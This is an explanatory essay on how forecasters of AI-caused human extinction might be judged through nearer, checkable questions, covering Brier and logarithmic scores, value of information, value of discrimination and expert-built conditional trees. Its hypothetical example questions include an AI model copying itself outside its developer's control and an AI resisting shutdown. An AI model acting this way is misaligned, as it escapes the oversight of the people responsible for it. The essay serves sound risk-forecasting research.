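# Judging forecasters of one-time AI catastrophes by nearer, observable questions

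## Why a forecast of an AI catastrophe cannot be scored, and what is tried instead

Forecasting the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) includes estimating the probability of outcomes that have never happened, such as AI causing human extinction before 2100. Informed people give very different probabilities for that outcome, so anyone who wants to act on a number has to decide whose to use. In weather forecasting or geopolitics, they could score each forecaster's track record by comparing old probabilities with what happened. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, so researchers have begun to look at questions that will be answered within a few years and have some connection to the catastrophe.

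The *ultimate question*, or U, is the catastrophic outcome of concern, and P(U) is a forecaster's probability for it. An *intermediate question*, or c, is a nearer question with a checkable answer, chosen because it seems to bear on U. It is hard to tell whether a forecaster's performance on c can be used to judge how much to trust their P(U).

### How forecasters get a track record

The usual way to score forecasters needs many questions, each with *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Once enough questions have resolved, the simplest check is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time, as when snow falls on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast of snow (an example from the statistics notes *Proper Scoring Rules*). Real forecasters can be far off. In *Verification of Forecasts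 Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that it had rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more.

Calibration alone is a weak test, though. In a place where it rains three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier's remedy was a single number that also depends on how well the forecaster tells one day from another. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be true. Then

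Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Suppose a forecaster gives Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being president of Syria at the end of 2016, and he still is. Her score is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. If he had fallen, f would have been 40% and her score 0.72. (The example comes from Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, who print 0.16 and 0.36. Those are the values on a halved scale, from 0 to 1, which is also common.) In Brier's own small sample of ten rain forecasts the forecaster averaged 0.19, while saying 30% every time, which was the true frequency of rain in the sample, would have earned 0.42.

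The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

Logarithmic score = ln f

The logarithmic score runs from 0 (best) down to minus infinity. The 60% forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if Assad stays and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if he goes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

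Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she reports 100% instead, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, which is worse. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If her score were simply f, with higher being better, she would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tried a rule of that kind on 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts. The forecasts were already overconfident, yet they scored best when the stated uncertainty was reduced to a twentieth of its original size.

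The Brier and logarithmic scores treat tiny probabilities differently, and many forecasts of extinction are in that range. Suppose one person gave an event one chance in a thousand, another gave it one in a million, and it happened. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 1.996 and 2.000, but their logarithmic scores would be −6.9 and −13.8. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for questions about threats to human survival. It adds that a forecaster who declares something impossible and then sees it happen can still recover under the Brier score, but never under the logarithmic score.

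Logarithmic scores also measure how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. The *Bayes factor* between two forecasters is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If one said 60%, the other said 30% and the event occurred, the Bayes factor is 2 in favour of the first, and someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first twice as much as the second. Gneiting and Raftery, following the statistician I. J. Good, explain that the logarithm of the Bayes factor equals the difference between the two logarithmic scores. They also warn that comparing scores is fair only when both forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others.

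### Superforecasters and domain experts

Much of what researchers know about track records comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The winner among five university teams, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers *superforecasters* and had them work together. Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. If their success had been mostly luck, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the following year.

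So forecasting skill exists and lasts, at least on this kind of question. But the name "superforecaster" can mislead, because it marks a cut-off on a continuous scale. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), observed that two percent of forecasters will always be in the top two percent, and he saw no evidence for a natural division into two groups. More important here, the tournament questions covered events between one month and one year ahead, according to *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), so they did not test forecasts for dates as distant as 2100.

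The other group people consult is *domain experts*, specialists in the subject of the forecast, such as AI or biosecurity. Their reputation as forecasters has been poor since 2005, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long study of political experts, who had trouble beating random guesses. Events that these experts called certain happened only 80% of the time, according to *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020). Tetlock does not think this makes experts useless, but he said in the *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that they know less than they think on some categories of question, and that on others they struggle to beat very simple benchmarks, such as extending a trend line.

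Karger and colleagues hypothesized that, in the study of catastrophes, superforecasters would predict better and specialists would be better at working out which early warning signs to watch. They also expected specialists to raise more false alarms in line with their own theories. For AI, neither the superforecasters' proven record on other subjects nor the specialists' knowledge of the field is enough to decide whose P(U) to use.

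### One event, decades away

U is hard to score because it comes without comparable questions to average over. Its uniqueness alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Mellers and colleagues got meaningful scores for forecasts of unique events by averaging over hundreds of questions like whether Assad would fall by the end of 2016. They did so even though, as they acknowledge, philosophers and economists have long disputed whether unique events have probabilities at all. Checking the calibration of a forecaster who says 0.12% would take a very large number of comparable questions, since at that rate only about one in 833 comes true.

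Long-range forecasts also resolve too late to guide decisions about AI today. Tetlock's older research included a few small exercises with long horizons. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), some of those forecasts could not resolve until 2022, and others will not until 2097. The delay may make the forecasts worse as well. Karger and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that people who won't get feedback for a long time, especially those attached to one big theory, make bolder forecasts that rely more on theory than on data.

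Even with unlimited patience, the result would be disappointing. Suppose forecaster A puts P(U) at 20% and forecaster B at 0.12%. These are wildly different views of the world. If AI does cause human extinction, the Bayes factor is 0.20/0.0012, or about 167 to 1 in favour of A, and nobody is alive to work it out. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the Bayes factor in favour of B is

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25

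After more than seventy years of waiting, someone who had trusted A and B equally would give B only about 56% of her trust, up from 50%. It would take fourteen independent results like that one to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in B's favor.

Forecasters' incentives go wrong too. Proper scoring rules make honesty the best policy only if the score arrives whatever happens. A forecaster who believes that P(U) is 20%, and who cares about her score, can notice that she will only ever receive one in the worlds where U fails to occur. In all of those worlds the best possible report is zero. Nothing in the Brier or logarithmic formula pushes her back toward 20%. (A catastrophe with survivors would escape this particular difficulty, since somebody could still keep score, but it would still be one event after a long wait.)

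### Nearer questions, in clusters

The proposal to work through nearer questions predates its use for AI. Page and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper that Tetlock wrote for IARPA, which proposed clusters of short-term questions that are each strictly checkable and that together can shift a larger debate. Scoblic and Tetlock brought the idea to a wider public in 2020, writing about US national security. They wanted to combine scenario planning and forecasting, two traditions that had little regard for each other. Scenario planners imagine several rich futures and decline to say how likely each one is. Forecasters give exact probabilities, but only for questions that pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that a genuine clairvoyant could answer without asking what the question meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?"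 doesn't. In a line that Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quoted, they complained that scenarios offer too panoramic a view to be useful and forecasts too narrow a one.

Scoblic and Tetlock's solution was to take a scenario and ask which checkable events would be early signs of it. One of their examples uses four futures for China in 2050 sketched by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For the future named "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control a certain disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than ten percent in 2023, and when its state television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. No single answer should decide anything, but if all the forecasts in the cluster move the same way, a government might start to adjust. Scoblic and Tetlock wanted the questions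 in a cluster to differ from one another, much as investors hold unrelated stocks, so that no single question, which may turn out not to matter, carries too much weight.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, soon tried this on its forecasting site, Foretell. Page and colleagues split three scenarios for 2025 into trends, and the trends into measurable quantities. They then looked for crowd forecasts that differed from a simple projection of past data. For example, the crowd forecast $505 billion in trade between the US and China in 2021, $142 billion below the projection, which Page and colleagues took as one sign of growing tension. The site's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, works in a similar way. Its *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes breaking a broad issue into drivers, then signals, then forecast questions. In both projects,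 people had to choose the signals by judgment. Page and colleagues acknowledge that a crowd can forecast a trade figure very well even if the figure is a poor measure of tension.

In 2022, Karger and colleagues applied the idea to existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. They called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" about such risks. They argued that organisers had become very good at scoring forecasts but were choosing questions to suit the scoring. Questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance, while the plainly relevant ones take decades. They proposed two lines of work. The first would produce better short-run questions, initially in clusters and later in *conditional trees*, branching diagrams that lead from near events to the catastrophe. The second would score people on the distant questions by *reciprocal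 scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, so that feedback comes in days. For the clusters, they wanted signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. They illustrated this with three signs that experts had picked in 2015 for a future in which AI upends white-collar work by about 2040.

One objection is that if accuracy falls toward chance after a few years, nothing learned in the short run will help with 2070 or 2100. Karger and colleagues replied that policymakers may not need long-range forecasts. They cited economic models in which a series of short-run forecasts does nearly as well as a long-run one, provided that decision-makers can keep adjusting as news comes in. This is a good answer for dangers that build up visibly. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that arrives with little warning, because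 decision-makers would not have time to adjust. Part of the disagreement between A and B is about which kind of danger AI poses.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the forecaster

Karger and colleagues also expected that choosing good early indicators would help with predicting the long-run risks, and would help most once the early results showed who was good at such questions and what methods they used. This expectation contains two different inferences, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as one.

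One of them is about the world. If c makes U more likely, then learning that c happened should raise P(U), just as seeing a barometer fall should raise your estimate of the chance of a storm. It doesn't matter who predicted c, or whether anyone did. The Foretell project and the China example are entirely of this kind.

The other inference is about the forecasters. If A gave c a high probability, B gave it a low one and c happened, A did better than B, and perhaps A's other opinions, including her P(U), deserve more weight. The event matters here only as a test of the forecasts people made beforehand, so a question can be excellent for one inference and useless for the other. If A and B both gave c a probability of 30%, we may learn a lot about where AI is heading from whether c happens, but nothing about which of them to believe.

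Short-run questions can help show which of two rival forecasters is better only if the rivals answer them differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock helped to found, ran a large tournament in which experts and superforecasters forecast existential risks. In a post written with Avital Morris, the institute reports that the two groups agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. If people who are very worried and people who are not worried make the same forecasts for 2030, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100.

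The question also has to be relevant to U, unlike Karger and colleagues' deliberately silly example of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. Two forecasters might disagree sharply about that, but the one who was right would only have shown some skill at forecasting baseball. A forecaster's P(U) rests on a view of how AI will develop and how people will respond, and only a question whose answer depends on those things can test that view.

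Success on c supports a forecaster's P(U) only if the same reasoning is behind both forecasts, which is the condition people most easily overlook. Karger and colleagues point out that someone can be accurate with a bad theory, or right for the wrong reasons. A subtler problem is that good reasons may support only part of a forecast. Suppose A correctly predicts fast progress in AI because she has studied trends in computing power. Her P(U) of 20% depends on those trends, but also on the claims that very capable systems would act against human interests and that people would fail to stop them. Her success supports only the part about trends, so B may have done worse on c and still be right about the other two claims.

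A small calculation shows how much the result depends on whether skill on nearer questions carries over to U. As before, A puts P(U) at 20% and B puts it at 0.12%. If we start by trusting them equally, the blend of their forecasts is about 10%. Let c be an event such as a leading AI company reporting, by the end of 2028, that one of its models copied itself to a computer outside the company's control. A gives c a probability of 50% and B gives it 10%. If c happens, the Bayes factor is 0.50/0.10, so equal trust becomes 5 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose for simplicity that neither forecaster then changes her P(U). If skill on c carries over fully to U, the new blend is (5 × 20% + 1 × 0.12%)/6, or about 17%. If none of it carries over, A has earned more trust on questions like c but not on U, and the blend stays at about 10%.

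| What happens | Weight on A's P(U) | Weight on B's P(U) | Blended P(U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before c resolves | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| c happens, skill carries over fully | 83% | 17% | 17% |
| c does not happen, skill carries over fully | 36% | 64% | 7% |
| Either answer, no skill carries over | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The approach is attractive because one question, resolved in a couple of years, can give a Bayes factor of 5, whereas waiting until 2100 would most likely give 1.25. But a factor of 5 is far from proof, since events to which people sensibly give a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. The step from 10% to 17% also depends on an assumption about the transfer of skill, which needs evidence other than the scores on c.

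In practice, both forecasters would also react to c itself, which the simplified example left out. Suppose A had said all along that P(U) would be 30% if c happened, and B had said 0.3%. With no transfer of skill, the blend rises from 10% to about 15%, only because the world has turned out to be more dangerous than it might have been. With full transfer, it rises to about 25%, and the extra ten points come from trusting A more. Someone who doubts that skill at forecasting c carries over to U should accept the first five points but not the extra ten.

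## Measuring how much a question bears on the catastrophe

Forecasters have time for only a few of the many intermediate questions about AI, so whoever picks the questions needs a way to tell which ones matter for U and which only sound relevant. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) uses two measures for this. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question c to change her belief about U. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. A question is a *crux* for someone if its answer would noticeably change that person's P(U).

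### Value of information

To get a VOI, a forecaster first gives P(U), P(c) and a *conditional forecast*, P(U|c), which is her probability for the catastrophe supposing that c happens. The fourth number, P(U|not c), follows from those three, because her P(U) has to be a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The next step is to put a size on each possible change of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a move from an old probability p to a new probability q, it is

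D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence is the difference between two expected logarithmic scores. A sceptic might put P(U) at 1%, then raise it to 3.37% after learning that c has happened. Judging by her new belief, she expects a logarithmic score on U of −0.147 if she reports 3.37% and −0.165 if she still reports 1%, so the divergence is about 0.0175. It is zero if she doesn't change her probability and positive if she changes it in either direction.

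VOI averages the divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

So VOI is the improvement in her logarithmic score on U that she expects from learning the answer to c.

Rosenberg and colleagues published two examples, which they chose to match the best question that a typical participant on each side had. The sceptic gives c a probability of 20% and would fall to 0.41% if it didn't happen. Her VOI is

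0.2 × 0.0175 + 0.8 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.0053

The worried expert starts from 25% and also gives his question a probability of 20%. He would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

0.2 × 0.1234 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

(These are natural logarithms. The VOI figures in the study itself use base 10 and are smaller by a factor of 2.3.)

On this reckoning the expert's question is worth more than five times as much as the sceptic's. But the comparison is unfair to the sceptic, who is already 99% sure of the answer to U and has much less left to learn. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, therefore report *percent of maximum* (POM), which is VOI as a share of what the forecaster would gain from learning the ultimate answer itself. To find that maximum, let c be U. Then P(c) = P(U), one conditional forecast is 100%, the other is 0%, and the VOI formula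 becomes

P(U) × ln(1/P(U)) + P(not U) × ln(1/P(not U))

which is the *entropy* of U, the standard measure of how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question. It is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Dividing VOI by it gives POM.

| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(U) now | 1% | 25% |
| P(c) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U) if c happens | 3.37% | 6.2% |
| P(U) if c does not happen | 0.41% | 29.7% |
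| VOI | 0.0053 | 0.029 |
| Entropy of U | 0.056 | 0.562 |
| POM | 9.5% | 5.2% |

After the correction, the sceptic's question scores higher. Learning its answer would reduce her uncertainty by almost a tenth in expectation, while learning the answer to the expert's question would reduce his by about a twentieth.

VOI also equals the entropy of U before c resolves minus the entropy expected afterwards. Information theorists call this quantity the *mutual information* of c and U. It is symmetric, so learning c would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about U, on average, by as much as learning U would reduce her uncertainty about c. The two calculations of VOI agree only when averaged over both answers to c. If c happens, the sceptic learns something but becomes less certain, as her entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.147 because 3.37% is closer to 50% than 1% is. A footnote by McCaslin and colleagues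 mistakenly equates the divergence with the fall in entropy when c happens. In *CruxBench*, a test of how well language models propose cruxes, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) prove that the two match in expectation.

### How much depends on the logarithm

Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often seems more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. Under plain VOI, however, the second move counts for more. Its divergence is about 0.0034, nearly nine times the first move's 0.0004. The first move counts for more only when each divergence is divided by the starting entropy, which gives 4.9% for the first and 0.8% for the second.

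A ranking of questions by POM depends on the scoring rule, and changing the rule can reverse it. If VOI were the expected improvement in the Brier score instead, the sceptic's question would be worth 1.4% of the maximum and the expert's 4.7%. The sceptic's question therefore ranks higher partly because the scoring rule is logarithmic. Dai and colleagues, drawing on an older review of rival measures, warn that these measures can order the same questions differently. The logarithmic version does seem right for extinction, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between tiny probabilities.

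Even a question about an alarming event can have a VOI of exactly zero, if the answer would not change the forecaster's P(U). The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, released with Rosenberg and colleagues' study, include forecasts from a sceptic, under the alias Eve, whose P(U) was 3%. One question was whether, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure a hundred people. Eve thought this 15% likely, but her P(U) would still be 3% if it happened.

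A question can have an enormous VOI simply because it contains the catastrophe, U, as "An AI catastrophe happens and so does something else" does. Such a question also can't resolve yes until it is too late to be useful. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), Molly, a Metaculus employee, explicitly rules out these overlapping questions. She also allows forecasters to be inconsistent. If thinking about a nearer question, c, leads someone from a P(U) of 10% to conditional forecasts that average out at 13%, she treats the discrepancy as a sign that c was informative. It may well have been informative for that person, but the resulting number mixes the value of the answer with the value of having thought about the question, and strictly it is no longer mutual information.

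VOIs can't simply be added up, either. Five questions with a POM of 5% each might together settle much less than 25% of someone's uncertainty if they are five ways of asking whether AI is progressing fast. They might settle more than 25% if a particular combination of answers would be alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants for forecasts conditional on several answers at once, so their figures don't show how much the questions would settle together.

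### Why a dramatic event can score low

Suppose the sceptic considers whether AI will cause a disaster that kills a hundred million people by 2030. If it happened, she would raise P(U) from 1% to 50%, a far bigger jump than any in the table. But she gives it only one chance in ten thousand. The divergence for the jump is 1.61, which contributes 0.00016 after multiplying by 0.0001. The other branch adds practically nothing, because she already expected no disaster and her P(U) would barely change. The POM is about 0.3%, roughly a thirtieth of the POM for the question that would raise her P(U) only to 3.37%.

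She can't escape this by imagining events that are both likely and shattering. Since P(c) × P(U|c) is one part of P(U), it can't exceed P(U), and therefore

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

A forecaster at 1% who gives c a 20% chance can rise to at most 5% if c happens. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Adeeb, whose P(U) is one in a million. He has to believe that his chance of ever learning something that raises it to 0.1% is at most one in a thousand. Anyone who says "I'm at 0.1%, but there's a fair chance I'll be at 5% by 2030" has contradicted herself and ought to raise her forecast today.

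A measure that helps to decide where to direct forecasting effort should give a low score to a question that will almost certainly resolve "no", because almost certainly nobody will learn anything from the answer. Such a measure is unsuitable for designing an alarm, since a smoke detector is worth having even though it will probably never go off. Rosenberg and colleagues deal with this by separately listing "red flags" and "green flags", the events that would move each group most, regardless of how likely they are.

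### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person at a time. To handle two, Rosenberg and colleagues first measure how far apart they are on U. If their probabilities are a and b, the disagreement is

D(a‖b) + D(b‖a)

The first term is what the second person would gain in logarithmic score by switching to a, if a were right, and the second term is the reverse. The sum simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. They then work out the same quantity for the two people's conditional forecasts if c happens, and again if it doesn't. Finally,

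VOD = disagreement now − [P(c) × disagreement if c + P(not c) × disagreement if not c]

A positive VOD means the two should, on average, end up closer together once c resolves, which makes c a *convergent crux*. A negative VOD makes c a *divergent crux*.

The formula uses a single P(c), but the two people may give c different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues pool these by taking the geometric mean of their odds. They turn each probability into odds, multiply the two, take the square root and turn the result back into a probability. If one person says 99% and the other 1%, the odds are 99 and 1/99, their product is 1, and the pooled probability is 50%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would give about 10% for c and about 10% for not c, whereas pooling the odds always gives two probabilities that add up to 100%.

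The simplest example concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, and she puts P(U) at 60% whether it does or not. Bob puts the chance of AGI at 1% and P(U) at 1%, but he would raise P(U) to 60% if AGI arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Their current disagreement is 2.95. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and grow to 3.53 if it didn't. Using the pooled probability of 50% for AGI, the expected disagreement is 1.77 and the VOD is about 1.19, or 40% of the original gap.

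The result depends heavily on the pooling. Bob thinks AGI has a 1% chance, so the expected disagreement using his own probability is 3.49, and he should expect this question to increase his disagreement with Alice. A VOD is an expectation based on a compromise between their probabilities, which neither of them holds.

In a second example, the question is whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. Alice gives this a 1% chance and Bob 44%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if the growth happens and well under 1% likely if it doesn't, so Alice puts P(U) at 1% and Bob at 40%. The question's VOD is 99.3% of its maximum because nearly all of their disagreement about extinction comes from their disagreement about growth.

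### When two forecasters agree about the nearer question

In both examples Alice and Bob disagree about c as well as U. If two consistent forecasters give c the same probability, VOD cannot be positive.

If both forecasters give c the same probability k, each one's P(U) is k × P(U|c) + (1 − k) × P(U|not c). The Kullback-Leibler divergence is *jointly convex*, which means that the divergence between two averages, taken with the same weights, is never greater than the average of the separate divergences. Today's disagreement is the divergence between the averages, and the expected disagreement after c resolves is the average of the divergences. The expected disagreement is therefore at least as large as today's, so VOD is zero or negative. It is zero only if learning c would change neither forecaster's P(U) or if they agree about U on both branches.

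Two forecasters can agree on the probability of catastrophe, P(U), while disagreeing about how a nearer event would change it, because P(U) averages over that event's possible outcomes. Suppose both give a new AI treaty a 50% chance of being adopted. One thinks catastrophe is 90% likely with the treaty and 10% likely without it, and the other thinks the opposite. Both therefore put P(U) at 50% today. Once they know whether the treaty was adopted, one will put P(U) at 90% and the other at 10%.

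The sceptic and the worried expert in the table both give c 20%, so they can serve as a test. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't say that the two examples were about the same question, but suppose they were. The question might be whether governments will bring in strict rules on AI. The sceptic would take such rules as a sign that the danger was real, while the expert would take them as a sign that somebody was dealing with it.

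- Now, at 1% and 25%, their disagreement is 0.84.
- If c happens, they stand at 3.37% and 6.2%, and it shrinks to 0.02.
- If c does not happen, they stand at 0.41% and 29.7%, and it grows to 1.36.

The expected disagreement is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 1.36 ≈ 1.09, so the VOD is about −0.25. The question is not a crux, even though a "yes" would almost end the disagreement, because both of them think a "no" is four times as likely, and a "no" would increase the disagreement. The VOD would be negative even if they read the event the same way. If c would instead raise the expert to 40%, and its absence lower him to 21.25%, the expected disagreement would be 0.91, which is still more than the current 0.84.

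So we can expect a question to shrink two people's disagreement about U only if they also disagree about the question's answer. That isn't sufficient, since they can also disagree about questions unrelated to U. But it rules out many attractive questions, including all those on which worried experts and sceptical superforecasters give the same short-run forecasts.

When the sceptic and the expert both say 20%, the Bayes factor between them is also 1, so the answer can't be expected to settle their argument by scoring or by persuasion. A question like the one in the table may still be very informative for each of them individually, with a POM of 9.5% for the sceptic and 5.2% for the expert.

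The AGI question is nearly the reverse. Its VOI for Alice is zero, because her P(U) is 60% either way, while for Bob its POM is about 42%. Yet the answer will favour one of them over the other by a Bayes factor of 99 to 1. Alice's forecast could prove far worse than Bob's and, by her own account, give her no reason to change her mind about extinction. Neither VOI nor VOD measures whether other people should then put less trust in her 60% estimate.

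### What would persuade someone, and what predicts catastrophe

Every input to these formulas is someone's opinion, so a question that has nothing to do with AI can score highly if a forecaster wrongly believes it matters. If a sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, believed that a Boston Red Sox win in the World Series would triple it, and gave the team a 5% chance of winning, the question would have a POM of 1.3% for her. That is higher than the median POM that the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave to any of their real questions.

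This is circular, and I don't think better elicitation removes the problem. VOI shows what would persuade a forecaster. Using it to judge whether c actually predicts catastrophe requires assuming that the forecaster's conditional forecasts are roughly right, which is a large part of what was in dispute. If a worried expert and a sceptic have different cruxes, we can't use VOI to tell whose crux better predicts catastrophe.

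A forecaster's P(U|c) is her prediction of how she would think after an event that hasn't happened, and she may not update as she said she would. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. There is already some discouraging evidence about language models. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on, then compared these with the points where many separate forecasts actually differed. The two lists overlapped less than a random shuffle would have produced. People may anticipate their own reasoning better than models do, but we shouldn't assume so.

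Two forecasters may also picture different events when they condition on the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues mention the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding off a government, while a sceptic pictures a glitch that technically meets the resolution criteria. Part of the gap between their conditional forecasts then comes from the wording, which also affects any VOD calculated from those forecasts.

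Dai and colleagues rely less on private opinion by using prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They had eight language models propose cruxes for 293 market questions, then measured the divergence between the average market price in the day before each crux resolved and in the day after. This can't give the VOI of a single crux, because only one of its two answers happens and nobody sees how the price would have moved on the other. Averaged over many cruxes, it gives a fair estimate of the VOI of a model's proposals. The best model scored 0.016 bits (a bit is 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used above), compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random.

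Small differences in a crux's wording could greatly change its score. After the 2025 jewel theft at the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. A crux about the arrest of a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the price jumped when police announced two arrests. A crux that required a suspect to be both arrested and charged scored only 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests.

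Market prices still reflect beliefs, and other news can move them on the same day. Dai and colleagues therefore also tested cruxes against outcomes. They gave separate forecasting models the answer to a crux and checked whether their forecasts of the final outcome improved. With the top model's cruxes, the average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better). Models whose cruxes moved prices more also tended to improve forecasts more. This kind of evidence would avoid relying on beliefs alone to judge a crux, but it requires hundreds of ultimate questions that have already resolved. There are none for human extinction, and a market on it would help little because nobody who bet on extinction could collect if it happened.

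## Getting such questions from experts with conditional trees

VOI can rank questions only after someone has thought of them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better questions by interviewing specialists about what would change their minds on human extinction from AI. They turned the answers into questions with resolution criteria and asked forecasters to rate them.

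Each interview produced a conditional tree, showing how far the interviewee's P(U) would move after each of a series of events.

### An hour with an expert

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people individually for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, most of them in AI safety or AI governance, and three were superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and their own contacts. They wanted a balance of opinions, but 13 of the 21 experts put P(U) above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The questions therefore mostly reflect what people worried about AI think would make things worse.

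The interviewer spent about ten minutes explaining the task, then asked for P(U), the probability of extinction, defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. After discussing the main factors behind that number, the interviewee had to name events that could happen by a certain date, were at least 10% likely, and would raise P(U) a lot. Five or ten minutes of brainstorming usually produced several candidates. The interviewee picked the best one, or combined a few, added some detail, and gave P(U|c), the probability of extinction if that event happened. They then did the same for a later date, and usually for a third, with each event a stronger sign of danger than the last. If someone's P(U) was already very high, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower it.

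One interviewee, whom the study calls CX, described this path:

- By 2030, AI systems lock large numbers of people out of some important part of their lives, and the response is inadequate.
- By 2050, powerful AI systems have lethal effects in the physical world, and the response is again inadequate.
- By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI, meaning one that reliably does what its designers intend.

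The 10% minimum was meant to steer people away from spectacular events that almost certainly won't happen, but interviewees proposed them anyway. Because P(U|c) can't exceed P(U)/P(c), the minimum also kept any event from multiplying P(U) by more than ten. The interviewees' events multiplied it by 1.9 on average.

The 10% minimum was looser in practice, because for the later dates it could mean 10% given that the earlier events had happened. A path of three events might therefore have only one chance in a thousand. McCaslin and colleagues later wondered whether a higher minimum would have been better, because people may have anchored on 10% when likelier events would have been more informative. They also regretted not asking for P(c), which is needed to calculate the interviewee's own VOI.

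The interviewers' initial dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 also caused trouble because they didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly. The early interviews with those people yielded less. Later interviewees could choose their own dates.

### Making an answer checkable

Few of these answers would pass Scoblic and Tetlock's clairvoyance test. If you asked a clairvoyant whether the response to an AI incident will be "inadequate", they would want to know who decides. McCaslin and colleagues didn't expect the experts to make their answers this precise, since most had little practice at writing forecasting questions and their time was short. Instead, a team of eight wrote precise questions from the interview notes.

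For each answer, one writer drafted several versions of a question and compared them. A good version kept most of the expert's idea, was practical to resolve, and wasn't exhausting for forecasters to read. The writer also had to imagine false positives, where the question resolves yes although what the expert feared hasn't happened, and false negatives, where it has happened but the question resolves no. The team sometimes moved a threshold or dropped a condition only because the event looked too unlikely or too certain to have much VOI. Such changes make a question more useful to ask but take it further from what the expert said.

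The study's count of 75 questions appears to include fifteen that never got finished criteria, in some cases because they were too similar to others.

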